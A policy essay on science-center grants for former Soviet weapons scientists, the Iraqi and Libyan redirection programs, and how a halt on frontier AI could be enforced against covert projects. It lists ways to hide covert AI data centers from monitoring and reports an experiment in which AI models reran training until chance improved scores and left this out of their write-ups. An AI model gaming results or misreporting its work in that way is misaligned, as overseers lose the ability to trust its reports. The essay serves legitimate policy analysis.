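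Schweitzer later gave the Rockefeller Foundation a gentler account, saying that the parties had decided in 2015 that the center had met its goal and should close. The board's statements contradict this. Russia alone decided to leave, and in 2011 six other former Soviet states asked for the center to continue beyond 2015, which it did.

Secrecy was another objection. Kevin Ryan, a retired US Army general at Harvard, told The Moscow Times that the FSB and the FBI had long worried that weapons scientists working together might reveal secrets, but that the Russians rated the risk higher. Fedchenko mentions concerns about foreign influence over Russian security and research priorities. The center also paid chosen scientists directly, so institute directors did not control the money.

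These complaints dated from the center's beginnings. Members of the Supreme Soviet had raised several of them in 1993, when Russia was too poor to act on them. The most likely explanation for the timing is that the government had never much liked the arrangement and by 2010 could afford to end it.

According to WMD Junction, nobody in Moscow stopped the withdrawal because Russian scientists, who valued the center, had lost most of their political influence, and the nuclear ministry, once the center's patron, had different priorities. The ministry's former head, Viktor Mikhailov, had helped found the center, but in 2007 the ministry became Rosatom, a state corporation that sold reactors to countries such as Turkey and Belarus. A columnist in the government's newspaper wrote that coordinating the center's work had "become a burden" for Rosatom. The Academy of Sciences was the obvious replacement,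 but it showed little interest and could not have opened the sensitive sites.

### What the exit reveals about the grants

Russia's withdrawal looks like a natural test of whether the grants had been keeping weapons experts in place. If they had, some experts should have left when the money ran out. No departure on the scale of the Miass attempt has become public since. Fedchenko, quoting Weiner, wrote in 2012 that the feared mass exodus "never occurred". The more recent Russian treason cases mostly concern China rather than Iran or North Korea.

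The grants had once been necessary, but by 2010 they made up a much smaller part of anyone's income. Around 2000, most employees in the nuclear cities Tikhonov studied earned less than $600 a year. At the top rate of $22 a day, 50 days of ISTC work paid $1,100, nearly twice a year's wages. By early 2003, average pay at the Snezhinsk institute was about $3,100 a year, so the same work would have added only about a third. The share was presumably smaller still when Medvedev signed his order.

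Rearmament makes the test even harder to interpret. The Moscow Times reported that Russia had begun a $700 billion drive to modernize its forces by 2020, which meant orders for the weapons institutes just as the foreign projects were ending. If few scientists left, the reason may be that the state's money replaced the sponsors'. Age also reduced the number who could leave. Officials in Moscow considered the center's mission complete partly because most Soviet-era weapons scientists had died or retired.

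Russia's exit is therefore reasonable evidence that it did not need the grants to prevent an exodus of scientists in 2015, but very poor evidence about whether it needed them in 1994, when the same institutes could not pay their staff.

An increase in departures could have gone unnoticed, because the visits and staff lists that might have revealed it ended along with the grants. If twice as many experts began helping foreign programs but outsiders were half as likely to notice each one, the number of known cases would stay about the same.

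Emigration figures would not settle the matter either. In 2007, officials at former Soviet institutes told GAO that foreign grants had kept key people from moving to the United States and other rich countries, and that there was little danger of scientists going to countries of concern. If they were right, most scientists who left because the grants ended should have gone there, which would have hurt Russian science without creating a proliferation problem. The 2022 invasion of Ukraine also drove many Russian professionals abroad for reasons unrelated to research funding.

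Comparing institutes within Russia would be more informative. Some had dozens of ISTC projects and others had few or none, but state pay rose in both groups. If experts left the institutes with many projects at a higher rate after 2010, the loss of grants would be a plausible cause. Researchers could also repeat Ball and Gerber's survey at the same twenty institutes, if Russian scientists could still answer such questions safely.

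The rearmament also revived an old argument about whether the grants had done harm. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, said in 2011 that by supporting weapons institutes, the center had probably undone any good it had done. Ryan replied that those institutes were little threat to the United States compared with the programs of Iran and North Korea, and that "we're not on the verge of war". Later events have made that reassurance less convincing. Sokolski's charge, though, depends on how much the institutes relied on foreign money. They relied on it very little in 2011, because the state was spending far more, but Kosyakov acknowledged that they had relied on it more in the mid-1990s.

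### Help that the Russian state chooses to give

The grants could make a scientist less willing to help a foreign government, but they could not stop the Russian government from providing that help itself. Russia has had new reasons to do so since 2022. Iran supplied attack drones for the war in Ukraine, North Korea supplied artillery shells and later soldiers, and technology is an obvious thing for Russia to give them in return.

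In September 2023 Putin met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, at a Russian spaceport and indicated that Russia would help North Korea with satellites. The two governments signed a mutual defense treaty in June 2024, and Russia and Iran signed a partnership treaty in January 2025. Help with satellites is sensitive because the technology overlaps with that of missiles, and American reviewers had once rejected an ISTC satellite launcher for that reason. The treaties and public remarks show that Moscow is willing to cooperate, but they don't show what, if anything, Russian engineers have taught anyone about weapons.

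State approval also reverses the effect of the barriers that Parachini and colleagues thought had kept most experts at home. A physicist who might have refused a private offer out of patriotism or fear of the FSB has no such reason to refuse an official assignment. In 1992 Russian police stopped the Miass engineers at the airport, but today Moscow could send missile engineers to Pyongyang itself if it wanted to.

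While the grants lasted, American sponsors could threaten to withhold money from institutes that worked with Iran, though the Bushehr dispute had shown that this gave them limited influence. After 2015 Russian institutes received no ISTC money, so the sponsors could no longer threaten to withhold it.

### The science centers in 2026

Both centers outlived Russia's departure, but the United States is now leaving one of them. On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international organizations as soon as possible. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the STCU but not the ISTC. The United States can leave one center and stay in the other because they are legally separate, an arrangement the funders kept in 2011 when they asked the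 centers to look into sharing administrative work.

| | ISTC | STCU |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Astana | Kyiv |
| Funding parties | European Union, Japan, Norway, South Korea, United States | European Union; United States withdrawing |
| Where it mainly works | Central Asia and the Caucasus | Ukraine, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova, Uzbekistan |
| Reported totals | Over 4,700 projects, about $1.5 billion | Nearly 2,400 projects, over $470 million |
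| Recent funding | Three research projects in December 2025 | $16.2 million approved for 2025 |

The STCU's figures come from Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026). Four months before Trump's order, the center's board met in Moldova with American representatives present and approved support for IMPRESS-U, a research program that the US National Science Foundation led and the Office of Naval Research helped fund. The State Department described the 66 organizations in general terms as redundant, wasteful, badly run or hostile to American interests.

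Two unnamed Western officials told Kyiv Post that the US withdrawal would leave sensitive materials less secure. *Trump Pulls US Out of 66 International Bodies, Including Ukraine Nuclear Watchdog* exaggerates the center's role by describing it as a body that oversees nuclear materials. The STCU pays for research and training and has no inspectors. The withdrawal more directly hurts Ukrainian scientists. The United States and the European Union had been working through the center to find opportunities for those the war had displaced, and the European Union must now continue without its larger partner's money or find another donor.

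The ISTC has moved further from its original purpose. Kazakhstan became its official host, with headquarters at Nazarbayev University, according to The Astana Times' *ISTC Opens Headquarters in Kazakhstan*. Representatives of ten members, including the United States, attended its board meeting in November 2024, but Canada and Belarus, which had taken part in 2011, were not among them.

According to ISTC, its board approved the center's 2026 budget and three Japanese-funded projects in December 2025. Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center will study how wild cereals adapt to radioactive contamination. A physics institute in Tajikistan will use sunlight to make hydrogen, and a university in Armenia will make it from farm waste. The center also takes part in training for chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies, including a medical preparedness project in Southeast Asia. This work is useful,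 but very little of it requires experience designing warheads.

The center's totals are hard to interpret. In *Kazakhstan*, its executive director, Angelieva (2025), put the number of scientists it had supported at 85,000. A Kazakh government report, *80th ISTC Governing Board Meeting in Tokyo* (2025), gives over 76,000, but this is probably out of date because it matches a figure WMD Junction reported in 2011. If Angelieva's numbers are right, the center has added about 2,000 projects since 2011 but only 9,000 scientists, or between four and five per project, compared with an average of 28 before then. The center may now count small contracts and training courses as projects.

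The report also states that more than 50 projects in Kazakhstan received more than $100 million over ten years and involved over 1,500 scientists. That is around $2 million per project, six times the average in the 1990s, which suggests that much of the money pays for something other than part-time research salaries.

The American withdrawal from the STCU may be a harder test of the grants than Russia's exit was, since Ukrainian scientists are losing a sponsor during a war, while Russian scientists lost theirs during an oil boom. But its effects will be hard to isolate, because European money continues, martial law keeps most men of military age from leaving the country, and Ukraine's own arms makers badly need engineers.

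## How AI researchers' circumstances compare with those of Soviet weapons scientists

Small part-time grants seemed worth trying after 1991 because the experts were poor, there were only tens of thousands of them, few had other work, and a weapons program needed both their help and material that was hard to get. AI researchers would be in a different position if governments agreed to halt frontier development, meaning work on systems more capable than any that exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a halt. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors a halt, but much of the paper is about how hard compliance would be to verify.

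### Pay before and after a halt

Around 2000, most employees in the Russian nuclear cities that Tikhonov surveyed earned less than $50 a month. Leading American AI companies advertise research jobs at several hundred thousand dollars a year, usually plus stock. A salary of $300,000 is more than 500 times what those Russians earned. The ratio exaggerates the difference in living standards, because Russian prices were much lower. Still, the Russians earned well below the Russian average wage, while an AI researcher on $300,000 earns about four times the American average.

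A few people earn far more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Altman was describing a rival's offers, but several OpenAI researchers did move to Meta that summer.

Companies pay this much because they are racing to build better models, so a halt would remove the main reason for such high pay. Scher expects investment in the banned research to shrink as the legal and financial risks grow. Companies could still run and sell their existing models, which would keep some engineers employed, though probably for lower pay. The stock many of them hold would probably lose value too.

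A researcher whose salary fell by two-thirds, from $300,000 to $100,000, would still earn more than the average American. Losing that much income might make people angry, and angry people can be recruited, but it isn't the hardship that the income argument for grants relied on.

Because AI researchers are paid more, a recruiter would also have to offer them more. Iran offered biologists up to $5,000 a month when a mid-level Russian researcher earned about $100. For most frontier AI researchers, $5,000 a month would be a large pay cut. Poor buyers could not compete, but a government that could afford the computing power for a covert AI project could probably afford the salaries too.

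Grants would be less attractive for the same reason. The ISTC's top rate of $22 a day was more than five times what the average Russian earned. The same multiple in the United States would be roughly $1,400 a day, or about $300,000 for a 220-day year. That would only match an American researcher's old salary, whereas $22 a day was far more than the Russian had ever earned.

Some AI researchers would be much more vulnerable if they lost their jobs. Doctoral students and researchers in poorer countries have lower pay and fewer savings. Many foreign researchers in the United States hold visas tied to their jobs and might have to leave within a few months of being laid off. A badly planned halt could therefore send experienced people to countries whose governments want to hire them.

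### How many researchers matter

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI. The estimate comes from an earlier draft agreement that Scher co-wrote, which gave a much wider range, from thousands when counting only technical staff at frontier companies to tens of millions when counting every software engineer and everyone at AI chip companies. Estimates of the Soviet weapons workforce also varied depending on who was counted.

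Scher's preferred figure, tens of thousands, is close to the National Research Council's estimate for Soviet weapons experts. A sponsor could plausibly keep track of that many people.

AI researchers would be easier to identify than Soviet weapons scientists were, but harder to keep in one place. Many have published under their own names, whereas a warhead designer's best work was in secret reports. However, AI researchers work for private companies and universities in many countries and change employers often, while Soviet nuclear experts were concentrated in ten closed cities and their government could certify what they had worked on.

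AI researchers are also easier to replace than Soviet weapons scientists were. Universities around the world teach machine learning, whereas people outside a weapons program could not learn to design a warhead by taking a course. Scher argues that the skills needed to advance the frontier of AI are still rare. That is probably true today, but a list of people with those skills would go out of date faster than a list of Soviet warhead designers.

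### Civilian work for the same skills

Soviet nuclear and missile specialists had few civilian jobs to move into. AI researchers can program, handle large amounts of data and run complicated computer systems, skills that banks, hospitals, drug companies and ordinary software firms need.

They can also move into AI safety, and some already are. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), contributions to safety and alignment research at OpenAI rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff switching from other work, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. The measure only roughly indicates where people put their effort, and these researchers still work at a frontier company. But it suggests that at least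 some of them can change fields within months, without retraining or moving house.

The most natural civilian jobs for AI researchers are also the closest to the banned research. Someone who makes an existing model cheaper to run may discover a way to train a better one. Scher would therefore count many people in legitimate AI jobs as high-risk and monitor them. Vyacheslav Danilenko's diamond business raised a similar problem. Still, the main problem for Soviet experts was a shortage of civilian jobs, whereas for AI researchers it would be telling permitted work from forbidden work.

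### Fissile material and computing power

A country that hired a Soviet warhead designer still needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, specialized plants. Other governments therefore had a chance to stop a weapons program even after failing to stop the recruitment. Computing power plays a partly similar role in AI.

Scher cites research on the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. About half of those innovations needed less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100s, chips common in AI data centers. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

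The difficulty comes later, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. The benefits of some of the most important innovations also vary with scale, so a small test can't show how much they would help in a larger system. A covert project would need much more computing power to find out which of its ideas were good, and still more to train a powerful model with them.

Scher's threshold for a small experiment comes to about 10<sup>21</sup> operations in total. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts training the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10<sup>25</sup>. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, eight of them could finish the experiment in about four days but would need roughly a century to train one of those models.

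A government could use more than eight chips, however, and about 2,900 could train the same model in 100 days using only a few megawatts of electricity. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for secret data centers with satellite images, heat sensors, electricity records, customs data and financial intelligence. They also list ways to evade these methods, such as building underground, pumping waste heat into a lake, using older chips or spreading the work over several small sites. They warn that rough measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations. A project on the scale of 2024's leading models might escape notice, though one trying to overtake the models of 2026 would need a much bigger site.

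Chips are also harder to control than fissile material because companies sell them in huge numbers for ordinary uses. Unlike plutonium, a trained model can be copied. A covert project that stole a copy could skip training, which is the most visible part of the work.

### Loyalty, law and limits on travel

Many of the barriers that kept Soviet experts at home, such as patriotism and fear of the security services, worked against foreign recruiters. But a covert AI project might be run by the researcher's own government. Scher's first example of a possible violator is a state running something like a secret Manhattan Project. Patriotism would then encourage people to join, and the security services would help hide the work.

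The law would give more protection than it did in 1992, when the missile engineers from Miass broke no Russian law by trying to leave. A halt would make the research itself illegal, possibly with prison sentences. Scher estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but says the figure is speculative and depends on enforcement. If there were 20,000 researchers before the halt, 1 percent would be the work of 200 people. A government could do a lot with 200 experts in one building, though the same number of scattered hobbyists might achieve little.

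Some AI researchers might also refuse because they agree with the restrictions. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned of new dangers from faster AI progress and called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules. Privately refusing one's own government is harder than publicly supporting a halt, but people with these views would be more likely than most to report a covert project.

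China already restricts foreign travel by some of its AI experts, much as the Soviet Union did with its weapons scientists. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The restrictions reportedly covered founders, researchers and executives, but Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* notes that the sources did not specify how widely they applied. The sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to The Standard's *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*.

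In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel. A Ukrainian summary of that report, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (InternetUA, 2026), adds that officials planned to extend the list. A Korean summary, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), notes that China had long limited travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and staff of state companies. Applying these limits to employees of private technology firms was new.

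China's published rules are firmer evidence than the anonymous accounts. Exit rules that took effect on September 15, 2026 let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens are suspected of breaking export or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) takes this wording from the state-run China Daily. Separate investment rules, in force since July, limit companies' ability to send technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

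China's main aim seems to be to keep its experts and their knowledge from American competitors. InternetUA reports that officials became more worried after Meta bought the Chinese startup Manus for $2 billion, a deal the government later forced Meta to undo. The controls would make it harder for a foreign covert project to recruit in China, but they would do nothing to stop one run by the Chinese government. They could help to hide it, because if a well-known researcher stopped attending foreign conferences, outsiders could not tell whether the person had joined a secret project or had been refused permission to travel.

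Travel limits can also encourage the departures they are meant to prevent. According to InternetUA's summary of Bloomberg's view, Chinese specialists with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. The Australian institute argues that democracies should avoid such controls and keep their experts through better research funding, a sense of civic purpose and carefully designed security rules. This approach is closer to that of the science centers, though the institute wants to keep talent at home rather than enforce a halt.

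### AI systems that do the research

Automation is the biggest difference between the two groups. After 1991 no machine could replace an experienced warhead designer, so a country that failed to recruit experts had to train its own. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do AI research, and their current systems already do part of it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) measures how much its researchers rely on coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. EconoTimes summarizes the company's estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help.

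| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Results varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better delegation could explain part of the improvement.

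In October the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. A senior weapons scientist paid at the ISTC's top rate would have earned about that much in 109 days. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher every day. Running time is a poor measure of the quality of the work, and researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgment.

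OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff, which suggests that computing power is already the scarcer resource for them.

Anthropic reports a similar trend. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The figure deserves some caution because Claude supplied some of the ratings behind it.

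The evidence that AI can come up with important ideas is weaker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a method human researchers had recently developed, which lets a model learn from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

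Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for its slower training, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training did better but still failed to match it, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

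Predictions are therefore hard to make in late 2026. Epoch's two models were no longer the newest when it published its results. When OpenAI sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, its researchers credited them to people, but they said an agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. A covert project starting today would still need experts to choose promising ideas and catch misleading results, but probably fewer than a year ago.

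Epoch's experiment also shows that computing power might be only a small obstacle. Eight chips could supply 3,000 hours of chip time in about 16 days. The models failed because they weren't good enough at research, not because the experiment needed a large data center. A covert project would also need chips to run the AI researcher itself, but Scher notes that running a model takes relatively few.

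### What automation does to policies aimed at people

Suppose a covert project needs 200 researchers' worth of work, and 1 percent of 20,000 experts, or 200 people, would join if asked. Suppose too that a grant program halves the number willing to join to 100, and that each person on the project has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The table shows what happens as AI takes over more of the work. All the numbers are made up.

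| Share of the work done by AI | People needed | Can the project still recruit enough people with grants in place? | Chance that someone reports it within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 150 | No | 95% |
| 90% | 20 | Yes | 33% |
| 99% | 2 | Yes | 4% |

At 25 percent, roughly the share Anthropic reports for Claude, the grants would leave the project 50 people short. At 90 percent, they would make no difference, because 100 volunteers would be far more than the project needed. The last column is just as important, because Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find covert projects, and a smaller staff means fewer people who might talk.

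Scher argues that most AI research today needs both human experts and computing power, but that it will need only computing power once AI can do the research. A secret data center could then run both the experiments and the AI systems that plan them, so paying every human expert to do something else would not stop the research.

The argument assumes that the project has a model capable of research. Scher therefore suggests that governments limit the development and spread of such models, for example by restricting how much computer code companies use to train them. These limits would help keep human experts necessary, but they would work much better before anyone had built such a model than afterward, when a government might already have stolen or kept a copy.

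Automation makes enforcement easier in some ways, because inspectors can monitor an AI system far more closely than they could monitor a person, with fewer legal and moral objections. But they can only monitor systems on computers they know about, and copies of a model are much easier to hide than people.

### Which conditions carry over

A halt would stop most public progress in AI, so how much research AI could do without people would depend largely on when the halt began. A response aimed at people can take years to set up. The ISTC, one of the science centers, opened more than two years after James Baker visited Chelyabinsk-70. By comparison, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

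| Condition | Soviet weapons experts after 1991 | AI researchers under a halt | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A countable workforce | Tens of thousands | Thousands to tens of thousands | Yes |
| Severe hardship | Very low pay, often late | Lower pay, but rarely poverty | No |
| Cheap grants | $22 a day was generous | About $1,400 a day might only replace lost pay | No |
| Little civilian work | Few comparable jobs | Many jobs, some close to banned research | No |
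| Barriers to helping a covert project | Patriotism, fear and travel limits | Law and personal conviction, but patriotism could favor the project | Only partly |
| A scarce physical input | Fissile material | Computing power, mainly for large tests and training | Only partly |
| Need for human experts | Essential | Still needed in late 2026, but for less of the work | Depends on timing |

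## Designing an engagement program for AI experts

The United States copied the science center model in Iraq from 2003 and in Libya from 2004. Both programs stayed small and ran into problems that a program for AI experts could also face.

### Iraqi weapons scientists after 2003

After invading Iraq in March 2003, American forces detained and questioned many scientists they suspected of weapons work. The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq* reports that other key scientists had gone to Syria and Sudan, and that the former head of Saddam Hussein's long-range missile program had reportedly fled to Iran. In December, State Department spokesman Boucher (2003) announced in *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts* a two-year program offering these experts work, both to keep them from helping countries of concern and to let them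 take part in rebuilding Iraq.

The department set up a center in Baghdad to pay scientists stipends and find them civilian projects, starting with desalination. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, put the cost at up to $20 million over two years. Jaffe's *US sponsors Iraqi scientists* gives at least $22 million, probably because it counts a $2 million opening phase separately. The American-led occupation authority also proposed spending more than $100 million on related work by 2006. But Hunter and Salama's *Iraq’s WMD Scientists in the Crossfire* found it difficult to trace how much money had gone to employing scientists.

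Nobody knew how many people the program needed to reach. The Washington Times (2003) reported an official guess of "hundreds" and other estimates in the thousands. Jonathan Tucker, who had also written about the Russian biologists, thought Iraq had trained more than a thousand PhDs to make weapons of mass destruction.

The center reached far fewer. Its head had signed up 116 people when he spoke to a reporter for Fox News' *Squirrel Expert Woos Idle Brains*. In January 2005 the State Department announced that about 120 Iraqi weapons scientists were working in other fields, according to UPI's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005). The numbers are so close that the department was probably counting everyone who received a stipend as redirected. By 2009 the total had risen to just over 140.

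The State Department's *Transition of the Iraq Scientist Engagement Program (ISEP)* (2009), a leaked cable, is unusually frank about the program's weaknesses. The program's Baghdad building was meant for scientists to meet, study and work in, but staff had mainly used it to hand out monthly stipends. The department planned to end the stipends by March 2010 and pay scientists only for services they provided. It also planned to include younger scientists who had useful skills but had never worked on weapons, although GAO had recently criticized the Energy Department for paying such people in Russia. The State Department still had about $9 million available for new work in late 2012, according to its *Iraq Nonproliferation Engagement Activities* (2012).

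The Energy Department ran a parallel effort. By May 2007 it had spent about $2.7 million and approved 29 projects, on subjects such as radon exposure and salt-tolerant wheat. GAO reported that the projects were short-term because of the fighting and that most had no commercial potential. Four years later the research grants were still one-year awards of $15,000 to $50,000, according to Betsill's *Middle East & North Africa Science & Technology Engagement Program* (2011). Grants of that size could support useful research but gave scientists little reason to plan a career around it.

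Taking part could also be dangerous. A former State Department official told Hunter and Salama that the most common explanation for attacks on scientists was that the victims had shown interest in working with the occupying forces. David Kay, who had led the American search for Iraqi weapons, said one scientist was killed immediately after talking to his team. David Albright thought Washington should help scientists leave Iraq instead of trying to keep them there.

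It is unclear how much proliferation there was to prevent. A White House assessment, *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise*, cites reports that Iran had approached Iraqi weapons and missile scientists. But Kay and Scott Ritter, a former UN inspector, thought these scientists posed little threat because their technology was out of date. Kay said a buyer would do better with the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had sold nuclear technology abroad. If Kay and Ritter were right, a lack of known defections would be weak evidence that the stipends worked.

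### Libyan weapons scientists after 2004

Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed in 2003 to give up his weapons programs, and American and British officials designed a redirection program together. The Energy Department estimated that about 200 Libyan scientists posed a proliferation risk. The Libyan government said it would keep paying them, so the department concentrated on converting weapons facilities. It helped scientists at Tajura, once Libya's nuclear research center, move into desalination and water chemistry. By May 2007 the department had spent only about $24,000 in Libya itself.

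Access to Libya's weapons scientists depended on the type of weapon they worked on. A State Department official told the Associated Press that Qaddafi allowed fairly free contact with nuclear scientists and biologists, according to Fox News' *U.S. officials program aims to prevent Libyan scientists and terror groups ties*. But he assigned minders to monitor and censor interviews with his chemical weapons experts, so visitors learned least about the only kind of weapon Libya had made in quantity.

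The 2011 civil war interrupted the program. The same official said the United States had tried to keep track of the scientists during the fighting and had found no direct evidence that anyone had recruited them. But officials were also asking American scientists to help draft a list of key Libyan researchers to locate. After seven years of engagement with a group of about 200, officials should already have had that list, and without it they would have had difficulty noticing if someone had recruited one of the scientists.

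### Agahi's case for engaging Iranian experts

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, reportedly killing at least 14 nuclear scientists. Agahi (2026), then an intern at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, argued in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* that the attacks had slowed Iran's program without removing the expertise behind it. Agahi offers the Soviet precedent as one possible solution and wants governments to treat keeping weapons scientists employed as part of nonproliferation policy.

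The number of surviving experts supports the argument. An interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts Iran's nuclear scientists and technicians in the thousands and says they could probably rebuild what the strikes destroyed within months. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security disagrees about how much knowledge survived. Its *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12 Day War* argues that knowledge can be "forgotten, lost, or suppressed", and that only a few people probably understood how the most sensitive parts of Iran's weapons work fitted together. Both could be right, since designing a warhead takes far fewer people than enriching uranium.

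Agahi also points out that Iran's parliament voted to expand enrichment after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020. The vote shows that the killing provoked a political reaction, but not that his colleagues could do everything he had done.

The harder problem is that Iran differs from Russia in 1992. The grants to former Soviet scientists went to people whose government had agreed to the program and could not pay them. The sponsors mainly feared that these scientists would help someone else. In Iran, the main fear is that scientists will rebuild the program at home, for a government that wants to employ them. Both Tehran and the scientists would have to consent, and the scientists have seen colleagues killed, so they have good reason not to give foreigners their names, specialties and workplaces. The proposal would make more sense as part of a settlement in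 which Iran gave up enrichment or accepted strict limits on it. Some of its experts might then need other work, and the government might accept foreign help in finding it.

### Which AI violators paid work could influence

An agreement to halt frontier AI development would provide the consent that is missing in Iran, at least on paper. But Scher's 28 mechanisms for checking compliance do not include paid civilian work. The nearest is "researcher education and outreach", in which officials explain the rules, the penalties and how to report a violation. Scher also suggests interviews with researchers and secure channels for whistleblowers, with rewards modeled on an American securities program that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The halt in the paper follows a 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which combines chip controls with restrictions on research. The draft would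 require governments to prohibit and prevent the banned work, but Scher mentions no provision in it for researchers who lose their jobs.

How much paid work could help depends on who is breaking the rules. Scher's most capable violator is a state with a secret project. If that state already has thousands of AI experts, foreign-funded jobs will hardly slow it down, because it can match the pay, appeal to patriotism or order the experts to work. A state with few experts would have to hire abroad, as Iran and North Korea did in the 1990s. A good civilian job could make a real difference in that case, particularly for foreign researchers who had lost both their position and their visa.

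Scher also considers established AI companies, which are known to inspectors and generally obey the law. Paying their researchers would do little to stop management from deliberately breaking the rules, and auditors inside the company would be a better defense. But a company that can no longer build better models still has an expensive research staff, which gives it an incentive to stretch the definition of permitted work. Contracts for safety or medical research could reduce that incentive by giving the staff something else to do. They would also keep a frontier team together and ready to restart, much as grants in Russia helped preserve weapons institutes. Funding individuals, and letting them take the money to another employer, would partly avoid this problem.

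The remaining violators are academics and small groups with limited resources. Scher thinks they may be ideologically motivated and will progress slowly, if at all, unless they discover a new approach. A salary will not dissuade someone who believes the halt is wrong, just as it would not have stopped Klaus Fuchs. But some people would turn to banned research because they had lost a job and still had a promising idea and access to a few chips. A research post could prevent many of them from doing so. They would be harder to find, since they may not belong to a company or institute that could nominate them. Vyacheslav Danilenko had no such employer when he called the Iranian embassy.

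### How an AI program could work

The countries in the agreement could fund a joint center, each contributing according to its share of the world's AI computing power. Countries with many experts would then both pay for projects and host them. The National Research Council's *Global Security Engagement* (2009) recommended basing future threat reduction programs on partnership, and Russia's resentment of its role as a recipient supports that recommendation. Shared funding would also make it harder for one government to end the program by withdrawing.

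Research on verification would be a good place to start. Scher's list includes methods that are not ready, such as checking what an AI chip is doing or proving which data a company used to train a model. People who have trained frontier models know how someone might cheat. Scher acknowledges that this research could also teach people how to evade the rules, so the center would have to restrict the most sensitive findings. Other experts could study the safety of existing models or apply them in medicine and science. Reviewers would examine each project before it began to make sure it would not advance the banned research, as American reviewers did when they turned down the ISTC satellite launcher.

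Posts should be full-time and last several years. Part-time ISTC grants left most of a scientist's working year unobserved, and one-year grants to Iraqi scientists offered little job security. Researchers should also be able to apply directly, without an employer's support. The center could check their experience through publications, employment records and former colleagues, which would be easier than verifying secret weapons work. It would need to check carefully, because more than half of the people in GAO's sample of IPP projects had not claimed any weapons experience.

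In return, participants would disclose their previous research, any other paid work, their access to large numbers of chips and any long absence. They would agree to a yearly interview and promise to tell the center where they went if they left. ISTC monitors had no right to ask what scientists did outside their projects, but asking about that would be the main purpose of monitoring AI researchers.

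With a few thousand participants, the center could feasibly spot suspicious departures. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 participants leave for ordinary reasons in a year and the center can confirm new jobs for 95 percent of them, leaving 50 unexplained absences. If a covert project has also hired 20 participants and given half of them convincing false jobs, the other 10 bring the total to 60. Investigators could look into all 60, and one in six would be a real recruit. Ten experts in the same narrow field who left the same city within three months would deserve more attention than ten unrelated people.

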